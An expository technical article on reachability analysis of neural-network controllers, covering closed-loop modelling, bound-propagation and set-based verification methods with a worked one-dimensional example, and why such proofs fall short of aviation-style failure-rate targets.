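# Reachability analysis of neural-network controllers, and why its proofs rarely meet long-term failure-rate targets

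## Neural-network controllers, reachable sets and failure-rate targets

A neural-network controller is a trained neural network, fixed during operation, that turns the measured state of a physical system into a command for it. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, where the network improves by trial and error in a simulator, or by having it imitate a slower controller that already works. A few such controllers have been used outside the laboratory. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a network, trained entirely in simulation, that turned the small satellite InnoCube to point in chosen directions, the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller. In July 2026 the US defence research agency, DARPA (2026), announced flight tests in which an AI agent controls an F-16 under human supervision.

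Engineers check ordinary flight software line by line against a specification. This rarely works for a neural network, because the only description of what it should do is usually the set of examples it was trained on. Reachability analysis computes which states the whole controlled system can reach and checks whether any are dangerous, without judging whether the network itself is "correct". When the computation succeeds, the result is a mathematical proof about a model of the system. Regulators and safety engineers, however, mostly ask for evidence that dangerous failures are rarer than some stated frequency.

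### The loop, one update at a time

The *plant* is the physical system under control, such as an aircraft, a car or a satellite. Equations of motion describe how it moves. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because the network's command changes the plant's motion, which changes the network's next input.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) describe the cycle in detail in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. At fixed intervals, a sampler measures the state of the plant, and the network computes a command from that measurement. The actuators hold the command constant until the next one arrives, while the plant keeps moving under it. In their model the network may need up to a full interval to compute, so each command takes effect one interval after the measurement it is based on. Simpler models assume that the command takes effect immediately.

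A loop small enough to work by hand has the same parts. Its state is a single number x, which could be a vehicle's sideways distance from the centre of its lane. From update k to update k+1 the state changes by the rule

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(x(k)) + w(k)

where u is the command and w(k) is whatever else pushes the vehicle in that interval, such as wind. The controller is a network of two neurons:

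u(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = 0.6 the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.6, so the command is −0.6. At x = −0.6 the command is 0.6. In general u(x) = −x, and the loop reduces to x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), so each update halves the error and adds the latest push. The loop updates ten times a second and fails when |x| exceeds 1.

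Computing −x doesn't require a neural network, but the right answer is obvious, so any slack that a method of analysis introduces is easy to see. The example is also close in form to what researchers use. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the next state as x + (F(x) + Bu(x) + ε)δ, where F describes how the plant moves on its own, B is how strongly the command u(x) acts, ε is the unknown influence and δ is the time step. The small loop is the case where F = 0, B = 5, δ = 0.1 seconds and ε = 10w.

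### What an analysis covers

Proving a loop safe requires first defining what the proof covers. The *state* is a list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, complete enough to compute later states from the equations of motion. The *initial set* contains the starting states the analysis covers, the *unsafe set* contains the states that count as failure, and the *horizon* is the length of time under study.

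Clavière and colleagues make these choices for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to carry on. The original design stores its advice in tables of more than two gigabytes, too large for older avionics, so researchers proposed replacing them with 45 small neural networks that take up about three megabytes in total. The state consists of the other aircraft's relative position (two numbers) and relative heading, the two speeds, and the turn command in force. In the initial set, the other aircraft, or "intruder", is crossing a circle of radius 8,000 feet around one's own aircraft, at any point and on any inward heading. One's own aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The unsafe set contains every state in which the two are less than 500 feet apart. The horizon is 20 seconds,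 with one update per second.

Each of these choices limits the result. A proof for speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second does not cover any other pair of speeds, and a proof for 20 seconds does not cover anything that happens later.

A *disturbance* is an unknown influence on the loop, such as wind or sensor error. The collision-avoidance analysis has none, so the starting state fixes everything that follows. An analyst can model a disturbance with a bound, which limits its size, or with a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each size. Reachability proofs normally use a bound. For example, one test problem in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, adds an unknown error of at most 0.0001 to the acceleration of a simulated car. For the small loop, suppose that x starts anywhere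 between −0.5 and 0.5, |w| never exceeds 0.1, and the horizon is ten updates, or one second.

### Reachable sets and over-approximations

The *reachable set* contains all states the closed loop can be in at a given time, or during a given period, from a given initial set and under every disturbance that the model allows. In the small loop, the largest possible value after one update is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.35, the smallest is −0.35, and every value in between can occur. The reachable set runs from −0.275 to 0.275 after two updates and from −0.2375 to 0.2375 after three, and it keeps shrinking. No trajectory comes near 1 within the second, so the modelled loop is safe over this horizon.

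Clavière and colleagues point out that when the plant's equations are nonlinear, as they are for a turning aircraft, the general question of whether a reachable state is unsafe is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) likewise treats exact reachable sets as intractable for nonlinear systems that contain neural networks. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually other states too.

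An analysis cannot compute the true reachable set exactly, but it can compute a simpler shape, such as a rectangle in two dimensions, that certainly contains it. If the rectangle doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the modelled system is safe. If it does overlap, the analysis can't determine whether the system can reach an unsafe state or whether the overlap contains only states the system can never reach.

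After one update, the small loop's reachable set runs from −0.35 to 0.35. A loose estimate of −0.9 to 0.9 would still prove that update safe, since it stays inside ±1, but an estimate of −1.2 to 1.2 would not, although the loop is just as safe. Akinwande and colleagues' procedure therefore returns "verified" or "inconclusive", and an inconclusive result does not imply that the system is unsafe. Most of the technical work in the field goes into computing tighter bounds in a reasonable amount of time.

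A method is *sound* if it never reports "safe" when the modelled system is unsafe. Over-approximation makes a method sound but causes false alarms. Soundness is also relative to the model, so a sound tool can certify a dangerous aircraft if someone gives it the wrong equations of motion.

### Why simulation cannot replace the set

A simulation computes one trajectory from one starting state and one sequence of disturbances. In the small loop, if x starts at 0.5 and w is 0.1, then −0.1, then 0, the state goes to 0.35, 0.075 and 0.0375. This is one path through the reachable sets, and there are infinitely many other starting points between −0.5 and 0.5.

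Simulation is good at finding failures. Researchers call the deliberate search for a failing run *falsification*. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods with weaker guarantees, effective for finding bugs but unable to prove that there are none. The tools in the competition combine falsification with proof. CORA, one of the four entrants in 2026, first simulates random runs of most test problems and attempts a safety proof only if none of them fails. If one fails, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation only approximates the trajectory.

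*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows how much a search by simulation can miss. Bak and Tran tried to prove an early neural-network version of the collision-avoidance system safe at all the speeds and angles it was designed for. They made assumptions that favored the system: perfect sensors, immediate execution of every command, and an intruder flying in a straight line. They worked backwards from the collision states on a version of the system that rounds the networks' inputs, and usually found a counterexample in less than a minute. The original networks also failed on replay.

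To test whether random simulation would have found the problem, they then ran one hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe encounters on average. With the aircraft at different altitudes and losing their vertical separation, the average was 0.07. That is seven unsafe encounters in 150 million, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none, even though the system allows collisions. In those seven encounters, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search had found an unsafe case at 964 feet per second.

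### Checking the network is not checking the loop

Most earlier work on these same networks was limited to *open-loop verification*, which shows that every output of the network is acceptable for a given set of inputs, without modeling the plant. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Closed-loop verification* analyzes where the plant ends up after many updates, as the network's commands and the plant's motion affect each other.

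The first does not imply the second, as the small loop shows. Its network has an open-loop property: the command always points back towards zero and is never larger than the error. If the same network controls a more responsive vehicle, so that the factor 0.5 becomes 2.5, the loop can fail even without the disturbance. From x = 0.5 the command is −0.5, and the next state is 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75. The state after that is −0.75 + 1.875 = 1.125, which is a failure two tenths of a second after the start. The network still has its open-loop property, but it overcorrects on this vehicle.

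Bak and Tran found something similar with aircraft. In one of their counterexamples, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commands a turn that brings it back in. Recognizing that turn as wrong requires knowing where both aircraft will be some seconds later, which a check of the network's outputs doesn't show.

The closed loop is also harder to analyse. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write plant and controller as a single function g that takes the state at one update to the state at the next. Enclosing all outputs of g for a box of states is already non-trivial when g includes a network, and the analysis must then repeat the step from the enclosure it has just computed. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes a fundamental challenge that results: because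 the network's outputs influence its next inputs, conservatism about the outputs compounds over time. The research community holds separate competitions for networks alone (VNN-COMP) and for closed loops (ARCH-COMP), and Sasaki and colleagues observe that most work still concerns networks in isolation.

### The target

A *failure-rate target* is a required upper limit on how often a system fails in operation. The best-known figure comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on certifying large airplanes, calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in a billion hours, or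 roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Clavière and colleagues cite this requirement at the start of their paper as an example of what the builder of a safety-critical system has to demonstrate. They then try to prove that no reachable state of their model is a collision. The proof covers every trajectory of the model, likely or unlikely, and assigns no frequency to any of them. Although "never" sounds stricter than "once in a billion hours", the proof is not a stronger form of the requirement, because the target concerns how often the real system fails, in whatever weather and with whatever faults it meets.

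In the small loop, with |w| at most 0.1, no trajectory from the initial set fails within one second. If a gust makes w equal to 0.9 for a single update while x is 0.35, the next state is 1.075 and the vehicle is out of its lane. The proof is still correct, because its assumptions exclude that gust, but the calculation doesn't include how often such gusts occur. The proof also covers only ten updates, while an hour of operation contains 36,000. A figure such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore needs more support than a proof that no modelled trajectory fails. The questions are what else we would have to know, and whether anyone can know it.

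## Bounding what the network can output

At each update the controller turns one measurement into one command. A reachability analysis works with a set of possible measurements, so it first needs the set of commands that the network could return for them. Suppose the example controller, u(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), can receive any x between −1 and 1. Its formula simplifies to u(x) = −x, but a general method has only the weights and the ReLUs.

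### Intervals

Interval arithmetic replaces each input and computed value in the network with a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The pass takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times.

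In the example, −x and x both lie in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x) both lie in [0, 1]. The command is the difference of the two, so interval arithmetic bounds it between −1 and 1.

That range is exactly right, but it doesn't show how the output depends on x. At x = 1 the network returns −1, while the interval allows anything up to +1, which would push the vehicle further out. The range is also exact only by coincidence. If the minus sign between the two neurons were a plus, the network would compute |x|, which never exceeds 1 here. Intervals would give [0, 2], because they allow both neurons to output 1 at once, although one does so only at x = −1 and the other only at x = 1. In a deep network, this kind of overestimate arises at every layer and widens the bounds on the next.

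### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input x, so the bounds still depend on x. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN and proved that two such functions always exist and can be written explicitly. At the time, an exact method could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. CROWN computed a guaranteed but looser bound for more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

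Weighted sums are already linear, so only the activation functions (here the ReLUs) need approximating. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. (The literature also uses u for this limit; the command is always written u(x).) If u is at most 0, the output is 0. If l is at least 0, the output is z. Only the undecided neurons, with l below 0 and u above 0, need an approximation.

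For an undecided neuron, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, state it as three constraints on the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint is the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends. It is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). This gap is at most a quarter of the interval's width, and on [−1, 1] it is 1/2.

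A linear-programming solver can use all three constraints together, but this is slow for large networks. CROWN keeps the upper line and replaces the two lower constraints with a single line, y ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output. For a lower bound, it substitutes the lower line for each neuron with a positive weight and the upper line for each neuron with a negative weight. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until the bound depends only on the network's input. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation to that of one backward pass in training. CROWN needs the limits l and u of each neuron beforehand, and it can compute them with the same procedure by treating that neuron as the output.

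In the example both neurons have the limits −1 and 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. With α = 1/2 the lower line is z/2. Substituting gives

u(x) ≥ −x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −x − 1/2

u(x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2 − x/2 = −x + 1/2

At x = 1 the command must therefore lie between −1.5 and −0.5, so it must point back towards the centre of the lane, which intervals could not show. Over the whole input range, however, these bounds give only [−1.5, 1.5], which is wider than the interval result. For a general α the bounds are −(α + 1/2)x ± 1/2, and the range is [−(1 + α), 1 + α]. Setting α = 0 recovers the range [−1, 1] but allows any command between −1 and 0 at x = 1, so the best slope depends on what the bound is for.

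Alpha-CROWN, developed by Xu and colleagues, uses gradient steps to search for slopes that give tighter bounds. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early may leave the bound looser but still sound. Better slopes in the early layers also tighten the limits l and u in later layers, whereas a linear program that starts from fixed limits can't tighten them. Xu and colleagues found that their optimised bounds could be both tighter than those from linear programming and faster to compute.

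The same method works for other activation functions that two lines can enclose. Tanh, for example, bends downwards for positive inputs, so a tangent lies above it there and a chord lies below. Zhang and colleagues also treat sigmoid and arctan. The supported operations listed by Li and colleagues include sines and products, which are common in equations of motion.

### Stars and zonotopes

Some tools instead carry a geometric set through the layers. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses *star sets*. A star consists of all points c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors and the coefficients a satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A star can exactly represent any convex shape with flat sides.

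A weighted sum changes c and the vectors but not the inequalities. At an undecided ReLU, the method splits the star in two where the neuron's input is zero, which adds one inequality to each half. It then sets the neuron's value to zero in the negative half. Both halves are still stars, so there is no approximation error. But each undecided neuron can double the number of stars, and identifying undecided neurons requires linear programming. The exact method also needs piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU or saturation, which clips a value at fixed limits. A faster variant encloses the neuron in the triangle instead of splitting the star, but adds some approximation error.

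In the example, the state is x = a, with a between −1 and 1. Splitting this range at zero gives one star for a ≥ 0 and one for a ≤ 0, and the command is −a in both. Because the state and command share the coefficient a, each command remains linked to its state. Tran and colleagues call this property crucial for analysing the closed loop.

A *zonotope* is a star whose coefficients each range over [−1, 1] independently, with no other constraints. Adding up absolute values gives its limits, so no linear programming is needed. Weighted sums are still exact, but ReLUs are not, because half a zonotope is generally not a zonotope. The usual remedy is to enclose an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines and add a new coefficient e for the uncertainty. For an input z in [−1, 1], the ReLU becomes z/2 + 1/4 + e/4. The example's command is then −x + (e₁ − e₂)/4, which is within 1/2 of −x, the same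 result as the linear bounds with slope 1/2. Zonotopes also handle curved activation functions. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, uses them for sigmoid and softmax as well as ReLU.

A *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products of the coefficients. The points (a, a²), for example, form a piece of a parabola, which no single star or zonotope can represent exactly. This helps when the plant's equations bend the set. Akinwande and colleagues describe CORA as analysing plant and network together in this form. The method replaces each activation function with a polynomial plus an error term, so it can handle tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU. The number of terms grows quickly, though, so a tool has to keep merging small terms into a coarser enclosure.

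### Splitting the problem

A single pass of bound propagation may be inconclusive. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes plain CROWN bounds as fast but loose, and unable to improve with more running time. *Branch and bound* can use the extra time to split an undecided problem into smaller ones and bound each again, continuing until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Suppose we want to prove that the example's command never differs from −x by more than 0.1. The linear bounds allow a difference of 0.5, so they are too loose to prove this. We can tighten them by splitting the inputs at zero. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0 and ReLU(x) is always x. Neither neuron is undecided, so the bounds give u(x) = −x exactly. They are also exact between −1 and 0, which completes the proof.

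This split fell exactly on the kink of both ReLUs. A split elsewhere would leave the kink inside one piece, but each ReLU's error is at most a quarter of the width of its input interval, so the error still shrinks as the pieces get smaller.

Splitting the input region into pieces suits controllers, which often have only a few inputs. Li and colleagues describe a common rule that splits the input with the largest product of width and coefficient size in the linear bound. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. This approach is impractical for images, because even a small one can have 3,072 input values. Tools then split on neurons instead, treating an undecided ReLU's input as positive in one subproblem and negative in the other, which makes that ReLU exact in both.

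Splitting on neurons has a complication, which the example can show. Take the subproblem in which the input of ReLU(x) is positive, so x ≥ 0 and the neuron outputs x. With the line for ReLU(−x) unchanged, the upper bound is

u(x) ≤ (1 − x)/2 − x = 1/2 − 1.5x

Plain bound propagation still maximizes over all of [−1, 1]. The maximum is 2, at x = −1, which the subproblem excludes, and this bound is worse than the one before the split.

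Beta-CROWN fixes this by adding a multiple of the split condition. Because x ≥ 0 in this subproblem, u(x) ≤ 1/2 − 1.5x + βx holds for every β ≥ 0. With β = 1.5, the x terms cancel and the bound falls to 1/2. A further split on ReLU(−x) recovers the true maximum, which is 0. Gradient steps find good values of β along with α. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) identifies this as the key innovation, because it avoids solving a linear program for each subproblem and lets a graphics processor evaluate thousands of subproblems at once.

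Xu and colleagues pointed out that ignoring the split conditions can also prevent the search from ever finishing. If both neurons in the example have non-negative inputs, then x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0. Without those conditions, the method bounds −2x over the whole interval and reports a possible command of 2, with no neuron left to split to tighten this bound. Their algorithm calls a linear-programming solver only in such cases. Akinwande and colleagues extend the splitting to the plant's equations, which is part of analyzing the whole loop.

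### Why exact answers are expensive

The reachability problem is to decide whether a network maps some input in one given set to an output in another. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear inequalities describe both sets. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in reasonable time in every case.

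The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network. Once each one is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can check it in polynomial time. The hard part is the number of on/off patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many of them can't occur.

The proof that the problem is hard turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). ReLUs can also force each input to be 0 or 1, because ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) equals 1/2 only at those two values. The clause values can add up to the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution,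 so a fast method that worked for all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

This applies to the worst case, and tools often do much better. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four tools solved an entire test set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

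### What size of network tools can handle

The field has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines the bounds and splitting methods described above. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by finding a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

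These are some of alpha-beta-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

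The number of parameters doesn't predict difficulty well. Some problems for the largest network change only a single pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided. The drone controller is the smallest network in the table, but its problems cover whole regions of states and include a model of the drone's motion. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of its true properties, and no other tool proved any.

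Results on the ACAS Xu networks show how much splitting contributes. The test set has 186 properties, each about a single decision of these networks, and 139 are true. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that uses CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 of these. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 139, as did PyRAT with zonotopes and nnenum with star sets. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds per property.

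A verification tool can have bugs even if its method is sound. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for alpha-beta-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. That may be a real advance, but this test set contains almost no false properties, so it would be unlikely to reveal a tool that wrongly reports "proved". In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another possible source of error, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic and deployed networks don't use it.

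### One decision at a time

All of these methods bound a single decision of the controller. In the example, the tightest possible bound is u(x) = −x for x between −1 and 1. The bound can't show that a loop is safe, because it also holds for the more responsive vehicle, which leaves its lane. It also doesn't limit the network's output once x has left the interval.

The ACAS Xu results have the same limit. Tools can now settle all 186 questions about what the networks advise, but this does not remove the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

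To predict the plant's motion, an analysis has to combine the bound on the network's commands with the plant's equations. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) describe a simple way to do this, which is to find the most extreme commands the network could give anywhere in the set and apply both extremes at every state. They reject it as excessively conservative because a real controller would almost never give both extremes at the same state. Their own method uses the linear bounds, in which the command still depends on the measurement.

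## Carrying the set around the control loop

A closed-loop analysis starts from the initial set and moves forward one control period at a time, a control period being the time between two commands. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the procedure that most tools share. In outline, a tool repeats four steps until it reaches the horizon:

1. Bound the commands that the network can give over the current set of states.
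2. Enclose every state that the plant can pass through during the period under those commands.
3. Check this enclosure against the unsafe set. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, and the tool either stops or tries again with tighter bounds.
4. Take the states that the enclosure allows at the end of the period as the next current set.

If the current set contains every state the loop can be in, the next set contains every state it can be in one step later. So if none of the computed sets overlaps the unsafe set, the analysis proves that the modelled loop is safe up to the horizon.

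Step 3 has to cover the whole period, because the plant keeps moving between updates. In the collision-avoidance system, two aircraft flying head-on at 700 and 600 feet per second close by 1,300 feet in the second between updates. They could be 650 feet apart at one update, collide, and be 650 feet apart again at the next, because the model keeps them flying after the collision. Checking only at the updates would miss that they came within 500 feet of each other.

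Some tools replace the equations of motion with a rule that jumps from one update to the next, as in the small loop, so the proof covers only that rule. Xie and Alanwar (2026) take this approach in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. They write that a proof about the continuous motion would also need a bound on the error of each jump and an enclosure of the motion between updates.

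### Integrating with guaranteed error

*Validated integration* returns a set guaranteed to contain every true trajectory, which an ordinary simulation does not. Many tools represent this set with a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, x − x³/6 with remainder [−0.00027, 0.00027] is a Taylor model of sin x for x between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding or multiplying Taylor models, or substituting one into another, gives another Taylor model.

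Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, describe how a tool finds a remainder for a trajectory it doesn't know. An equation of motion x′ = f(x) is equivalent to

x(t) = x(0) + ∫ f(x(s)) ds, with s running from 0 to t

The tool guesses a Taylor model for x, substitutes it into the right-hand side and compares the result with the guess. If the result lies inside the guess, the guess contains the true solution. If not, the tool widens the remainder and tries again.

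Suppose x′ = −x with x(0) = 1, and we want to bound x over a tenth of a second. We guess that x stays within ±0.01 of 1 − t. Integrating the equation with this guess gives 1 − t + t²/2, give or take 0.01t, which differs from 1 − t by between −0.001 and 0.006. This range lies inside ±0.01, so the guess is valid. Repeating the step with the new range narrows it to between −0.0006 and 0.0051. The true solution, e⁻ᵗ, is 0.0048 above 1 − t at t = 0.1.

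A network's command stays constant during the period, so the tool can treat it as an extra state whose rate of change is zero. The tool can then integrate the plant's equations over the enlarged state while tracking how the command depends on the state that produced it.

### Ten updates of the small loop

The small loop shows how much depends on that link. Let x start anywhere between −1 and 1, with no disturbance, so each update replaces x with x + 0.5u(x). Suppose the current set runs from −r to r.

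Interval bounds also put the command between −r and r. Adding half of that range to the range of x gives −1.5r to 1.5r. The range grows because the calculation includes the case where x and the command are both r, although the network's command is −r when x = r.

The linear bounds, with slope 1/2, put the command within r/2 of −x. The next state is then within r/4 of 0.5x, so the next set has a radius of at most 0.5r + 0.25r = 0.75r, compared with a true radius of 0.5r.

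| Updates | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.24 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.056 | 0.00098 |

After one second, the interval bounds include positions 57 times further from the centre than the edge of the lane, although the vehicle is actually within a thousandth of the centre. The linear bounds overestimate the final radius by a factor of 58, but they still prove the loop safe.

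The result also depends on the slope α. For α between 0 and 1, the next state is within r/4 of (0.75 − α/2)x, so each step multiplies the radius by 1 − α/2. With α = 1 that factor is 0.5, which is exact. With α = 0 the radius never shrinks, even though this slope gives the tightest range for the command on its own. A tool that finds the tightest bounds on the network before passing them to the plant would therefore use α = 0, the worst slope for the loop.

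### Lost dependence and wrapping

The false growth in the interval column comes from *lost dependence*. The calculation treats the command as independent of the state, although the command is a function of the state. False growth can also come from the *wrapping effect*, which can occur only in two or more dimensions, when a tool has to enclose a set in a shape that doesn't match it.

Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at each update, and the tool stores sets as boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If the starting set is a square, the smallest box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. The next update rotates that whole box, including the corners that no true state occupies. After eight updates the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

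Wang and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to compute a box only when one is needed. The tool keeps the original square and the list of turns, and multiplies the turns together. Eight turns of 45 degrees make a full circle, so the final box is exact.

Taylor models can still suffer from wrapping. The polynomial part keeps its dependence on the variables, but ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic treats the remainder as a box. POLAR-Express therefore applies the same remedy to the remainders as they pass through the network's layers. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

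### Writing each state as a function of the start

Wang and colleagues divide tools into two groups. Some compute only the range of states at each update. Others, including POLAR-Express, express the current state as a polynomial function of the starting state, plus a remainder. Since the command is a polynomial in the same variables, terms can cancel when the tool adds the command to the state.

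In the small loop, a straight line can approximate each ReLU on [−1, 1] to within 1/4, and the second-degree polynomial that POLAR-Express would use approximates it to within 1/8. The squared terms from the two neurons cancel exactly in the command, leaving −x with an error of at most 1/4. The bound on the next radius is then 0.625, compared with 0.75 for straight lines of slope 1/2.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on a cruise-control task with six state variables, POLAR-Express finished its proof in under 3 seconds. A simple combination of alpha-beta-CROWN for the network and Flow*, a Taylor-model tool, for the plant was still inconclusive after 1,806 seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN is fast, but the loose sets it passed to Flow* slowed every later integration.

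The hardest task was a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) with twelve state variables. POLAR-Express proved its property in 529 seconds. The simple combination failed after three control steps, and NNV, a star-set tool, failed after one. JuliaReach, which uses zonotopes and Taylor models, completed 25 steps before its sets grew uncontrollably. Verisig 2.0 tracks dependence, as POLAR-Express does, but so slowly that it hadn't completed the first step after almost five hours.

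The developers ran these tests themselves in 2023, and some of the failures were software faults. CORA's computed sets for the quadrotor didn't contain the simulated trajectories, though a sound over-approximation must contain them. CORA has had new releases since then.

CROWN-Reach is a more polished combination of linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the plant. According to Shen and Chou, tools of this design typically convert the Taylor model to plain intervals before it enters the network, which loses part of the dependence at every update. Their tool, DiffReach, avoids the conversion by requiring the upper and lower linear bounds on the network to have the same slope. The pair then forms a Taylor model of degree one that can go straight back into the plant's equations.

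### Polynomial zonotopes and wide sets

CORA keeps the dependence through the shared coefficients of its polynomial zonotopes. Sums and products of these sets are exact, but replacing a function such as a sigmoid or a sine with a polynomial adds an error.

Most tools take that polynomial from a Taylor expansion, which is very accurate near one point. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar showed why this fails on wide sets. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is finite for all real x, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary points ±πi. A Taylor expansion around zero therefore converges only for x within π of zero. On [−4, 4], the degree-10 expansion is wrong by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, and higher degrees make the error larger.

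A Chebyshev polynomial approximates the function over the whole interval instead of around its centre. At degree 10 its error on [−4, 4] is 0.00044. Xie and Alanwar proved that this approach works for sets of any width, with the required degree growing roughly in proportion to the width.

They then ran the same zonotope software with each kind of polynomial on two small oscillators, with initial sets chosen to be difficult. The task was to prove that the state stays within 3.2 of zero in each coordinate for 100 steps and ends within 0.5. The Taylor version lost its enclosure at steps 17 and 21 and returned UNKNOWN, while the Chebyshev version returned PROVEN for both oscillators. Neither oscillator contains a trained network, although one uses a sigmoid to adjust its damping.

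On published test problems with network controllers, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved every specification, and their sets agreed to eight digits. The results differed only after Xie and Alanwar enlarged the initial sets. On TORA, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, the Taylor version failed at 82 times the published width, while the Chebyshev version still worked at 100 times. Switching to Chebyshev polynomials doesn't help with ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a kink and no singularity off the real line. The switch is therefore most useful for wide initial sets and sharp sigmoid-like functions.

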